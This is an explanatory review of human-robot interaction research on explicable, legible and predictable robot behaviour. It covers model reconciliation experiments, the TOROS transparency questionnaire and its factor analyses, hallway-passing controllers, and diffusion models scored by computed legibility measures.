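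To test the trade-off, 27 people played the commander in a game. Each player saw 12 maps with a proposed route and judged whether it was the best one. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each explanation took off 5. In these scenarios, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 facts of explanation. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one fact. The plans people would expect needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, nearly three times that of the robot's best plans.

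Players asked for explanations less often when the route was the best one on their own map, but still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute these requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of working out the best route. A plan that meets the definition of explicable may still puzzle someone who can't easily check it.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) appears to report the same experiment in more detail, since the participants, scoring and cost figures match. The two papers are therefore probably not independent evidence. Both mention 382 cases that required explanations, but 27 people with 12 maps each could produce at most 324, so the exact rates are uncertain.

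The 2018 paper adds that most players who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. After a complete explanation, however, the correct answer was always that the route was the best, so a player who simply trusted the robot would have answered correctly. Trust is less likely to explain why players also tended to answer correctly when a partial explanation showed only that the route was possible.

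In a separate study with the roles reversed, 22 people explained routes to a teammate with a faulty map by marking corrections on it. Twelve had no instruction to be brief, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other 10 had to use as little information as possible and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Because the instructions told participants to correct the map, the study suggests that people can produce such explanations, but not that they would choose to. Many participants added written comments anyway, and some compared the costs of different routes.

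### How well does the robot know its observer?

The robot with the protruding arm could choose its explanation because it knew how long the person thought each route would take. The 2017 work on model reconciliation assumes that the robot has the person's complete model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. The taxonomy allows for weaker planners, but Chakraborti and colleagues observe that almost all the work they reviewed assumed perfectly rational observers.

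This is a strong assumption even for simple tasks. In another experiment by Sreedharan and colleagues, participants described the route they expected a robot to take across a grid. The researchers kept only the 22 of 34 who described a straight line. Some of the other 12 may have been careless, but others may have expected a different route. The remaining participants found the same roundabout plan slightly more surprising on a map that offered more good alternatives (8.2 against 7.6 out of 10, p = .04). People apparently judge a plan partly by what else the robot could have done, so estimating their surprise also requires knowing which alternatives they have noticed.

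A robot can try to use people's feedback to learn what they expect, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will fit a particular person. Expectations also change. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will have less need for explicable behaviour as they get used to a robot's quirks, while predictability and legibility will remain useful because people still have to coordinate with the robot.

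Recent projects keep the idea of reconciliation but relax these assumptions. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows the user's mental model, since users would find it cumbersome to describe that model in full. Its system uses a large language model to predict how the user's model differs from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own data. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) drops the assumption that one side is right. The human and the robot may each know things the other doesn't, so they correct each other in conversation.

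The method in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) needs much less knowledge of the person. The robot explains an action only if it is likely to be surprising. An action is likely to be surprising if it doesn't follow from the person's order, doesn't usually accompany the previous action and doesn't match a sequence the person has seen before. For example, a robot might explain that it is driving to the dishwasher because the door is closed and the robot intends to open it. This rule helps the robot decide when to speak, but unlike a complete explanation, it can't show that the plan is better than the alternatives.

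### Has the taxonomy caught on?

The taxonomy is most useful for making researchers state what the observer knows. Researchers have to tell people the goal when they study explicability or predictability, and withhold it when they study legibility. But the taxonomy doesn't cover how the qualities interact when people are unsure about both the goal and the plan. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), four of whom, including Sreedharan, had helped write the taxonomy, take this up in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. They say that the taxonomy doesn't provide a single setting for all the measures, and they use the "unknown" hypothesis to build one.

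Planning researchers have taken up much of the vocabulary. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by planning researchers, gives plans an explicability score and treats explanation as model reconciliation. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) defines predictability by counting possible completions, and asks language models to judge a Fetch robot by that definition. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) starts from the taxonomy's passive observer and extends the problem to robots that people can't always see. Such a robot might choose a path where the observer has a better view of it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, posted in 2026, takes its definition of legibility from the taxonomy, but the planning research it reviews dates from 2020 or earlier, so the paper is weak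 evidence of current usage.

Motion researchers have less reason to change their terms, because they already have formulas from Dragan and colleagues. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps that group's sense of "predictability". So when a robot is called "predictable", readers still have to check whether people expected its whole plan or could only guess the rest once it had begun.

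## Do people perceive transparency, legibility and predictability as separate qualities?

Researchers drew all the distinctions described so far, and people who watch or work with robots may not make them. If they don't, a questionnaire with separate sections on legibility and predictability may record the same opinion twice.

The most thorough attempt to find out is *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, which Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues posted as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in December 2025. It introduces the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS), a questionnaire about how transparent a robot seems to the person watching it. The researchers suspected from the start that people might not clearly distinguish these qualities. People make sense of the world largely by predicting it, so someone who understands what a robot is doing may also feel that it is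 predictable.

### From 64 statements to 26

Angelopoulos and colleagues began with three parts of transparency: legibility (what the robot is doing), explainability (why) and predictability (what it will do next). *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review, calls this division one of the most common ways to understand the term. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a fourth part, *meta-understanding*, a person's general grasp of how the robot works. They wrote 16 statements for each part, and people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some statements are negative, such as "The robot's actions are unpredictable", to counter people's tendency to agree with whatever they read.

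They then used *factor analysis* to see which statements belong together. Suppose people who say that a robot's next steps are clear also tend to call its behaviour predictable, but these two answers are much less closely related to whether they found its explanations useful. The first two answers probably reflect one underlying opinion, and the third a different one. Factor analysis identifies such groups across all the answers. The presumed opinion behind each group is called a *factor*, and a statement's *loading* is a number for how closely it goes with that factor. Researchers use *exploratory* factor analysis to find the groups, and *confirmatory* factor analysis to test whether a proposed grouping fits a set of answers, ideally from new people. Neither method shows what an opinion is about, so researchers name the factors by reading the statements in them.

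The exploratory analysis used answers from 322 people. The usual rules for choosing the number of factors gave different results. A plot of how much of the variation in answers each factor explained suggested one major factor, but it levelled off only after four or five, and another rule gave seven. Angelopoulos and colleagues started with five. Over several rounds, they removed statements that fitted no factor well or fitted two about equally, and factors with fewer than three statements. They also cut near-duplicates, which left 26 statements in three factors that they named illegibility (10 statements), explainability (7) and predictability (9).

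Only five of the 16 legibility statements remained, split across three factors. Three were in the illegibility factor, "I feel informed about the robot's activities" was in explainability, and "The robot's actions are obvious" was in predictability. Participants apparently did not treat legibility, as the researchers had worded it, as a single quality.

The three factors were also closely related. People's scores on them correlated at .73 to .75, so any two sets of scores shared 53% to 56% of their variance.

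### Eight picture stories

The same 322 people took part in an experiment in which each saw one of eight picture stories about a robot on its way to a charging station. The stories covered every combination of high and low explainability, legibility and predictability, with about 40 people per story. If people perceive the qualities separately, changing one should mainly affect its own factor.

The table gives the size of each effect as partial eta squared, described earlier.

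| What the story changed | Effect on illegibility | Effect on explainability | Effect on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | .13 | .23 | .12 |
| Legibility | .03 | .02 | .02 |
| Predictability | .07 | .04 | .07 |

All nine effects were statistically significant, and the changes did not noticeably strengthen or weaken one another's effects. Contrary to expectation, the change in explainability had the largest effect on every factor, including perceived predictability (.12, against .07 for the change in predictability). The change in legibility barely affected illegibility, and both of the other changes affected it more.

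Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that any manipulation of transparency mainly affects perceived explainability, but in this experiment that was true only when they changed explainability itself. The change in predictability affected perceived explainability least.

### One impression, or unequal changes?

People may form a general impression of how well they understand the robot that affects all their answers, instead of judging each quality separately. The high correlations between the factors are consistent with this.

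Alternatively, the changes may have differed in strength. An explanation may have been easier to notice than the changes that made the robot legible or predictable. It may also have carried more than one kind of information. If a robot says that it is going to the charging station because its battery is low, the listener learns its reason, goal and next step, and would be right to call the robot more predictable.

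The pretest gives some support to this second reading. The researchers showed 66 people four different stories and asked one question about each quality. For the charging story, the published averages imply that raising predictability increased all three ratings by 1.1 to 1.2 points, while the other two changes increased them by 0.4 to 0.9. So predictability had the strongest effect in the pretest, but explainability did in the main experiment. Between the two, the researchers changed the colouring of the pictures because highlighted objects had given away the robot's goal to three participants. With so few people per version, the difference in order could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the relative strengths of these effects as fixed.

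If people had only one general impression, the size of one change's effect relative to another's should be about the same in every column of the table. For illegibility and predictability, changing explainability had a little under twice the effect of changing predictability. For perceived explainability, it had nearly six times the effect. So people seem to separate explainability from the rest, at least to the extent of noticing whether a robot explains itself. The experiment provides no comparable evidence that they separate illegibility from predictability.

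To decide between the readings, researchers would first have to make the three changes equally strong. They could use a separate performance test for each change: how early people name the goal, how often they pick the right next step, and whether they can give the reason. They would adjust the stories until each change improved performance on its own test by the same amount, then give the questionnaire to new participants. People would be separating the qualities if each change had its largest effect on its own factor, but not if all three changes affected every factor about equally.

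A movement that improves one quality and worsens another, such as the curved reach for the right-hand bottle, would be even more informative. People who rate from a general impression should rate both qualities higher or both lower, while people who separate them should rate the goal as clearer and the path as odder. Lichtenthäler and Kirsch's participants separated the two in much this way. Researchers would have to add statements to TOROS for this test, because none of the existing 26 covers whether the robot behaved as expected.

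### Is "illegibility" the opposite of legibility?

Motion researchers use "legibility" to mean that people can quickly infer a robot's goal from its movement. The most typical statement in the illegibility factor is "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me". Others are "I cannot comprehend the robot's inner processes" and "I am confused about the robot's general objectives".

Legibility tests and the illegibility factor measure different things. Someone who sees the arm swing to the right may know within half a second which bottle it is reaching for and still have no idea how a robot works. That person would score well on a legibility test but also report high illegibility. An engineer who built the arm might score poorly on the test but report low illegibility. The illegibility factor also includes nothing about speed, and participants in the first experiment saw still pictures,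 which can't show how early a movement reveals its goal.

The origin of the statements explains much of this. Six of the ten came from the meta-understanding set, three from the legibility set and one from the explainability set. The statement closest to the motion researchers' definition was "I cannot anticipate what the robot's goal is". Angelopoulos and colleagues had classed it under predictability but dropped it because it fitted no factor well enough. It loaded on both the factor that became predictability (.39) and the one that became illegibility (.33).

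"Felt lack of understanding" would be a more accurate name for the factor. A researcher who wants to know whether a curved reach *seems* more legible would do better to use the predictability factor, which includes "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions". That factor differs from predictability as Dragan and Srinivasa define it, because its statements don't require the observer to know the goal.

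### Pepper on video

The second experiment tested the 26 statements on 901 new people, about 300 each in English, German and Italian. Each person watched either a high-transparency or a low-transparency version of a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot. The researchers expressed the difference between the two versions' average scores as *Cohen's d*, which divides that difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. A d of 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

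For the overall score, d was 1.99, a gap of about two points on the seven-point scale. It was 2.91 for explainability, 1.62 for predictability and 1.13 for illegibility. TOROS can clearly detect a big difference between two robots. But the two videos differed in all three qualities, so the experiment can't show whether people tell the qualities apart. Five of the seven explainability statements mention the robot explaining something, so if Pepper gave explanations in only one version, the high figure for explainability may mostly reflect people reporting that fact.

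People rated predictability after they had seen Pepper reach its goal. Angelopoulos and colleagues had reason to expect *hindsight bias*, the tendency to feel that an outcome was predictable once it is known, to push ratings for both versions towards the top of the scale. The ratings still differed clearly between versions. However, ratings given at that point reflect whether the behaviour made sense in retrospect as well as whether anyone could have foreseen it.

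The researchers then compared four ways of grouping the statements. The table shows each grouping's comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1. The researchers count values above .90 as acceptable.

| Grouping | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor for everything | .774 | .774 | .809 |
| Two factors, positive and negative statements | .827 | .831 | .857 |
| The original four parts | .917 | .881 | .930 |
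| The three TOROS factors | .930 | .890 | .943 |

The single factor fits badly, which is good evidence against the idea that people form one undivided impression. For the same reason, Angelopoulos and colleagues advise caution with an overall score that averages the three factors. But the original four parts fit almost as well as the final three, so the data provide only weak grounds for choosing between them. The German version falls slightly short of the threshold, and its RMSEA, another measure of misfit, was .093, above the limit of .08. The three factors therefore describe German speakers' answers less well.

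A reviewer of the article raised a more basic objection, that the illegibility factor might reflect wording rather than a quality of the robot. Eight of its ten statements are negative, compared with two for predictability and none for explainability, and negative statements often group together just because they are negative.

Angelopoulos and colleagues replied that a model with two factors based only on wording fits poorly, as the table shows. They also suggested that people notice a lack of clarity more readily than clarity, which would explain why the negative statements worked best. The poor fit rules out wording as the only thing that separates the answers. But the two-factor model also combines the positive statements on explainability and predictability into one factor, which could be enough to make it fit poorly, so wording might still account for part of the illegibility factor.

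The loadings from the first experiment suggest that negative wording affects how the statements group. The two positive statements in the illegibility factor have its weakest loadings, and both were nearly removed for fitting two factors. The two negative predictability statements lean towards the illegibility factor. Researchers could test this better by keeping the three factors and adding a fourth that affects every negatively worded statement. They could also reword the illegibility statements positively and check whether those statements still form a separate factor.

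### Why average scores can't cross languages

Comparing scores between languages requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the questionnaire works in the same way for each group. Researchers test it in steps, each stricter than the last:

- *Configural* invariance means that the statements form the same groups.
- *Metric* invariance means that each statement is equally closely tied to its factor.
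- *Scalar* invariance means that people with the same underlying opinion give the same average answer to each statement, whichever language they read it in.
- *Residual* invariance means that the leftover variation in each answer is also the same.

TOROS passed the first step. Angelopoulos and colleagues also count the second as passed, although the fit became significantly worse there. TOROS failed the third and fourth steps.

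The third step, scalar invariance, matters most for comparing averages. Suppose English and German speakers find a robot equally puzzling, but the German word for "mystery" sounds stronger, so German speakers are less likely to agree with it. Their average illegibility score will be lower, and a reader could wrongly conclude that they understood the robot better. Without scalar invariance, researchers can't tell from the averages whether the groups differ in opinion or only in how they respond to the wording.

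The failure is probably somewhat worse than reported. The article gives a comparative fit index of .906 for both the second and third steps, even though the measure of misfit used to calculate it rose sharply between them. Based on the other reported figures, the index for the third step should be about .893.

The gap between languages was largest for illegibility, where English speakers differed from each of the other groups by almost half a standard deviation. The direction of these differences is unclear because the reported results can't all be right. According to the text, German speakers scored below English speakers, who scored below Italian speakers, yet German and Italian speakers did not differ significantly.

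Angelopoulos and colleagues call the result partial invariance and cite Robitzsch and Lüdtke, who argue that groups can be compared meaningfully even without invariance. Partial invariance usually means that researchers have identified which statements lack invariance and allowed for them, but Angelopoulos and colleagues report no such analysis. There is also no outside evidence, such as a comprehension test in each language, that the gaps between language groups are real. Comparisons within one language avoid this problem because everyone reads the same words. The scoring of the Italian version is worth checking before use, though, because the Italian sheet in the accepted manuscript appears to be misaligned by one line. It lists a statement about useful explanations under illegibility and marks it for reverse scoring.

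### Other questionnaires, and what nobody has checked

Most studies still write their own questions and divide the subject differently. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023), legibility was measured by how well participants understood *why* the robot moved as it did, which would count as explainability in TOROS. Separate questions covered whether people understood what the robot would do next and whether it had behaved as expected, a distinction missing from TOROS. *ExpressMM* (2026) reports a 19-statement questionnaire for 23 students who had watched a live robot demonstration. The questionnaire groups the clarity of the robot's intentions under ease of understanding, but predictability under trust, safety and comfort. A more predictable robot would therefore score as more understandable on one questionnaire and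 more trustworthy on another.

TOROS could reduce this variety if people use it unchanged. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask researchers to keep all the statements, or to retest the questionnaire if they alter it. Retesting is hard in a small study because it calls for a confirmatory factor analysis, and Angelopoulos and colleagues took 300 people as the threshold for a robust one. In *SHRIMP*, for example, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 35 people plan kitchen tasks for a pair of robot arms. They report that an interface where people could see and edit the robot's plan improved transparency, compared with one that hid it. A sample that size is enough to compare interfaces, but far too small to check an altered questionnaire by factor analysis.

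To validate TOROS, its developers compared it with questionnaires on trust and acceptance. In the first experiment, the overall score correlated at .68 with trust in the robot's performance. Another reviewer asked whether the field needed a new scale that agreed so closely with existing ones. The developers answered that transparency should influence trust but is not the same thing, and that the Pepper videos affected TOROS scores far more than performance trust scores (d = 1.99 against 0.73).

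The correlation with trust also varied by language. For performance trust, it was .68 in English but .32 in Italian, and for moral trust, it was .37 in English and .05 in Italian. The weak correlation with moral trust is odd because, according to *Brain-Robot Interface for Exercise Mimicry* (2025), the trust questionnaire includes transparency in moral trust. Perhaps people understand "transparent" in the questionnaire as honest or open rather than easy to understand.

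All of these comparisons are between different kinds of self-report. Neither experiment tested whether people with high scores could say where the robot was going, identify its next action or explain what it had done, and no later study seems to have done so. Participants only watched the robot, and the developers acknowledge that the scale still needs testing on people who interact directly with a robot.

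The gap matters because users who don't understand what a technology is doing may not feel that anything is missing, as Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach point out in a 2026 article. Someone who confidently misread what Pepper was doing could still rate it highly on all three factors.

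## Does a high legibility score mean that people cope better with the robot?

Questionnaires such as TOROS record how well people feel they understand a robot. Research on legible motion relies more on other evidence, and uses the word "legibility" for three different measures:

- a score that a computer calculates from the robot's path
- how early and how accurately people who watch the movement guess its goal
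- how smoothly people act when they share a task or a space with the robot.

Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiments linked the score to people's guesses about the robot's goal, with modest effects in a few simple scenes. Later studies suggest that this link is weak, and that a legible movement helps someone acting alongside the robot only if it conveys what that person needs to know.

### Ten scores and one set of guesses

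Researchers who propose a new way to plan legible motion usually produce one path with their own method and another with an older one, then ask viewers to guess the robot's goal in each. Comparing ten methods in pairs like this would take 45 experiments. Each experiment would also cover only a path or two, so it would give little evidence of how a method performs elsewhere on the table.

In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) designed a set of movements by hand, without using any of the methods they were testing, and collected people's guesses about them once. They then calculated the scores that ten methods from six papers would give these movements, and compared the scores with the guesses using Spearman's rank correlation. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

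For the first set, they filmed a robot arm making eight different reaches towards one of three coloured objects. They cut each film off at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the movement, which gave 32 clips. Each of 640 online participants saw the four clips of one movement in order and guessed the target after each.

Most correlations were around .5. The method with the highest correlation uses people's guesses about the goal in its calculation, so it takes as much work as running an experiment. Wallkötter and colleagues instead recommend a score by Bodden and colleagues, which compares the direction of the hand's movement with the direction of the goal.

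Even a correlation of .5 may overstate how well the scores measure legibility. People generally guessed better when they saw more of a movement, so any number that rises as the hand nears the object would correlate with the accuracy of their guesses, even if it couldn't separate a clear movement from an ambiguous one. Some methods subtract points for long paths. Clips that show more of a movement also show a longer path, so these methods' scores fell as the guesses improved. The researchers say this is why methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, had negative correlations. Comparing only clips that stop at the same stage would remove these effects, but would leave just eight clips to compare.

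Most of the scores ranked the clips similarly, but Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated only weakly or moderately with the others. Two papers can therefore both report improved "legibility" using scores that would rank the same paths differently. The researchers ran each method with its published settings, and tuning them might have brought some scores closer to people's guesses.

### The view from the side of the table

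The second set tested viewing angle. Wallkötter and colleagues showed 102 people the first half of two simulated reaches, from one of three angles. The share of correct guesses changed with the angle, but most of the scores don't include viewing angle, so they give a movement the same value wherever the viewer is.

Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with the guesses here because it rated the straighter reach as more legible, while viewers did better with the other. This is weaker evidence against the score than it sounds, because there were only two movements. A score that leaves out the angle can only rank one above the other, so the result amounts to a single wrong ranking. The paper also lists this score among those where lower is better, although its formula gives higher values to more legible paths, so the sign of the correlation is in some doubt.

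Nikolaidis and colleagues had already included the viewing angle. Their planner projects the path and the possible goals onto the flat image the observer sees, then applies the usual legibility formula to that image. From the side of the table, a swing to the right is hard to see, but the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the planner raises the hand to show that the robot is reaching for that bottle. This path is no less efficient than the swing, but it scores lower on the original legibility measure.

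The planner can also account for objects that block the view. The robot then moves straight while it is hidden and exaggerates its motion only where people can see it, because they can't learn anything from a detour they don't see.

The researchers tested both ideas online with videos of a moving dot, pausing three times to ask viewers what the dot's goal was and how confident they were. Planning for a blocked view improved legibility by about half a standard deviation among 94 people, calculated from the reported statistics. Planning for a side view improved it by about 0.3 of a standard deviation among 196 people. Both paths became less legible late in the side-view video. The dot moved down towards the goal, but lower in the image also meant nearer to the viewer, so several viewers thought the dot was changing its mind.

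The difference was larger with a simulated robot arm. Viewers guessed correctly 20% of the time when the planner ignored their viewpoint and 44% when it took their viewpoint into account. But if they were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's illustrations, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A rate of 20% would then mean that a path meant to be legible led most viewers to guess the wrong bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the arm's path may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

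Viewpoint may also explain a surprising result in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018). The researchers first filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles, with and without instructions to make their target clear to someone watching. People trying to communicate took longer (750 milliseconds against 650), opened their hand to its widest earlier in the reach and often changed their grip. They seldom exaggerated their path, and the main exceptions were two people in the pilot who already knew the research.

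The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated arm, in every combination, and had 30 people guess its target from videos. They scored each correct guess by the fraction of the video the person had watched, and each wrong guess as 1, so lower was better. The average score was 0.53 with no cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone and 0.44 with all four cues. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that exaggeration may have failed because viewers saw a flat video from one angle and because the arm always exaggerated sideways. They analysed the 96 videos each person watched as if they were independent, so the smaller differences between cues are uncertain, but the harm from exaggeration was among the larger differences.

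### When the person has a part in the task

Viewers of a video can give it their full attention, and a wrong guess matters little, but someone working with a robot has to act on the guess. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion helps people working with a robot on a shared physical task. The study compared legible and predictable motion with *functional* motion, which reaches the goal and avoids collisions without regard to what the partner can infer.

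"Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration" used both objective measures and participants' own judgements. Collaboration was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion. Functional motion could harm coordination, which made the task less efficient and gave people a worse impression of the collaboration.

This is the most direct evidence that legible motion does more than help people guess the robot's goal. However, the partner in this task was trying to coordinate with the robot and could use its goal to do so. The result therefore supports legible motion for tasks of that kind, but not for every encounter between a person and a robot.

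Knowing the goal early could also help people stop a robot's mistakes. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* builds on the expectation that legible motion will let people see sooner whether an arm is heading for the wrong place. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* uses data on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm. It predicts when people will intervene from computed legibility and other measures, such as task progress. Because it doesn't separate the contribution of legibility from that of the other measures, it can't show whether more legible motion makes people intervene sooner.

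### Five ways to pass someone in a hallway

Goyal and colleagues tested legible motion on people who had to get past the robot. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory, and had 45 participants walk back and forth, putting a coloured sticker on a board at each end. A wheeled robot always drove the other way, so the two met head-on during each of the six crossings in a trial. Every participant met five versions of the robot's controller, in a balanced order:

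- *Destination* rewarded motion that made it clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- *Fixed side* rewarded motion that made it clear on which side the robot would pass. The researchers assigned the side at random.
- *Adaptive side* did the same, but chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
- *Social Momentum*, an earlier method by Mavrogiannis and colleagues, reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from the movements of both.
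- *No legibility* aimed only at reaching the end efficiently and safely.

The destination controller applies the usual idea of legibility most directly, but it can add little in a hallway, because the most legible path there is also the most predictable one. Suppose the robot starts at one end and an observer thinks it may be heading for the far end or staying where it is. Once it has driven 1 metre straight ahead, returning to the start would make its path 2 metres longer than staying there, while continuing to the far end would add nothing. If paths are scored by length, Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gives the far end a probability of 0.88. If the robot instead drives 1 metre at an angle and ends up 44 cm to the side, the probability falls to 0.87, so straying from the expected path makes the destination no clearer.

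Legibility and predictability again differ when people need to work out which side the robot will take. They can tell from an early move to one side, but not from a straight path down the middle.

The table shows the average results. Participants rated competence and discomfort on nine-point scales. The last two columns come from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing the main results.

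| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Seconds before the closest pass when a safe gap was settled | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 | .23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 | .19 |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 | .18 |
| No legibility | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 | .14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 | .09 |

Participants judged the two adapting controllers significantly more competent than the other three. The difference between 4.62 and 5.05 was not significant, so the ratings show no benefit from making the destination legible, and don't show that it was worse than having no legibility term.

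The results for people's movements were similar. Their average acceleration, which rises when they speed up and slow down abruptly, was highest with the destination controller. All three controllers that signalled a side produced significantly smoother walking than either the destination controller or the one with no legibility term. Participants complained that the destination robot "ignored my location" and took the path they were on.

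The researchers also asked people directly about legibility, with the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". The answers did not differ significantly between controllers. One likely reason is that "where" can mean the end of the hallway, and everyone knew the robot was going to the opposite end. Asking which side the robot would pass on would have better tested what three of the controllers were designed to convey.

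### Did people understand the robot, or did it make room?

Because answers to the direct question showed no difference, Goyal and colleagues looked for signs of understanding in the recorded movements. At each moment, they calculated how close the person and the robot would come if neither changed speed or direction. They measured how long before the closest pass this predicted gap rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. They interpreted a longer time as a sign that the person had worked out the robot's passing side earlier.

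That interpretation is open to doubt, because the gap depends on how both the person and the robot move. If the robot swerves early, the predicted gap widens even if the person hasn't noticed. The controllers that settled the gap earliest also generally had the robot do more of the avoiding, so people may have walked more smoothly because the robot got out of their way.

The fixed-side controller helps separate the two explanations. It chose its side at random, so it wasn't accommodating the person, and in about half of its encounters the robot and the person passed on the less usual side. People still walked more smoothly than with the controller that had no legibility term, which suggests that an early signal helps in itself. But the fixed-side robot also did somewhat more of the avoiding (.18 against .14), and people rated the two controllers equally competent. The researchers acknowledge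 that signalling a side is hard to separate from resolving a conflict in a hallway.

Two features of the set-up limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The robot moved at no more than 0.33 metres per second, less than a third of participants' walking speed, so people had plenty of time to react. The researchers also tuned each controller separately, so some of the differences could come from the tuning.

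### The same hallway with a phone

In the second study, 45 new participants did the sticker task while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot used only the adaptive-side, Social Momentum and no-legibility controllers. Goyal and colleagues took the undistracted comparison data from the first study, so they did not randomly assign people to be distracted or not.

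Distracted people reported about twice the mental demand and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. Their ratings no longer differed significantly between controllers, but they still walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with a controller that had no legibility term. The adaptive-side controller's advantage in smoothness was not significant.

The evidence that distracted people fail to notice the benefit of legible motion is weak. When the researchers tested directly whether distraction changed the effect of the controllers, they found no sign that it did on any measure, including the ratings. A significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in another don't by themselves show that the groups differ. The results also didn't support the researchers' expectation that legible motion would matter more under distraction.

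The timing measure also gave odd results. A safe gap was settled 2.35 seconds before the closest pass with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no legibility term. All three times are longer than in the first study. If the measure reflected understanding alone, people busy with a phone would have understood the robot sooner than people watching it. Slower walking explains only a little of the increase. Distracted people may have kept further away, or the robot may have reacted differently to them, since its movements were more abrupt in this study. The measure is useful for describing how an encounter went, but it needs to be paired with a direct test of what people inferred.

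### Generators that mark their own work

Many recent systems for legible motion have not been tested with people. They use *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise step by step into something like their training examples, in this case robot paths.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* describes a system that lets a designer choose how legible a robot's path should be, from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). The system learned from paths labelled with a computed score, which depends on how strongly each position suggests the true goal. In simulation, the paths changed smoothly with the setting, which shows that the system learned the labels. But the test used a version of the same score, so it can't show whether the labels match how legible people find the paths.

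The paper also reports a score based on distance from the wrong goal:

distance score = sum over all steps t of (distance from the wrong goal at step t)² ÷ t

Dividing by t gives early steps more weight. In a simulated reach with a robot arm, the new system scored 3.88 for one target, compared with 3.85 for an earlier legible generator and 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model.

The formula doesn't include the right goal. In the earlier example with two bottles, the hand is 2.50 units from the left bottle halfway along the straight path, and 4.61 units from it after the first leg of the detour. If the hand moved the same distance straight backwards, away from the table, it would be 6.14 units from the left bottle. It would then get the best score of the three at that step, even though it would be equally far from both bottles and give no clue to its goal. The systems in the paper did reach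 their targets, so their movements weren't this extreme, but a wider swing could still raise the score without making the goal any clearer to people.

Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, address the cost of unnecessary exaggeration. Their system checks whether another object lies within an ellipse around the robot's route. If one does, the system produces a legible path, and otherwise an efficient one. They judge it by a combined score:

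T = (1 − w) × D + w × E

D scores distance from the wrong goal, similar to the score above but without the square, and E is higher for shorter paths. The weight w rises with the distance between the two goals, so the combined score rewards detours when the goals are close together and short paths when they are far apart.

For the robot arm, the new system scored 0.74 when the objects were well separated, against 0.43 for the earlier legible generator, which exaggerates everywhere. When the objects were close, the earlier generator scored slightly higher (0.61 against 0.58). The system therefore switches between styles as intended. But because the score rewards this switching, it isn't evidence that people want the robot to switch, or that the ellipse covers the cases where they would be confused. Both papers leave tests with people to future work.

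Computed scores are still useful for finding faults in a planner or discarding weak versions before recruiting participants, because they take little effort to compute, are repeatable and can cover thousands of paths. They can show that one path is better than another for the observer the formula assumes. To find out whether real observers resemble that one, researchers need participants who watch the robot, and to find out whether people need the information, they need participants who have a task of their own. The destination controller in the hallway was designed to satisfy the formula, so it would have looked successful if judged by its score alone.

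### Showing what the robot thinks the person wants

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did test their system on people in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, but they changed what legibility refers to. In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot estimates the person's goal and helps. The person knows the goal but can't see whether the robot has guessed it correctly, so they may keep steering when they could let go.

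The robot chooses movements that reveal its guess. For each possible action, it compares how likely a user who wanted the guessed object would be to make that movement with how likely a user who wanted the most confusable alternative would be:

Legibility of an action = log(probability if the guessed goal is right ÷ highest probability for any other goal)

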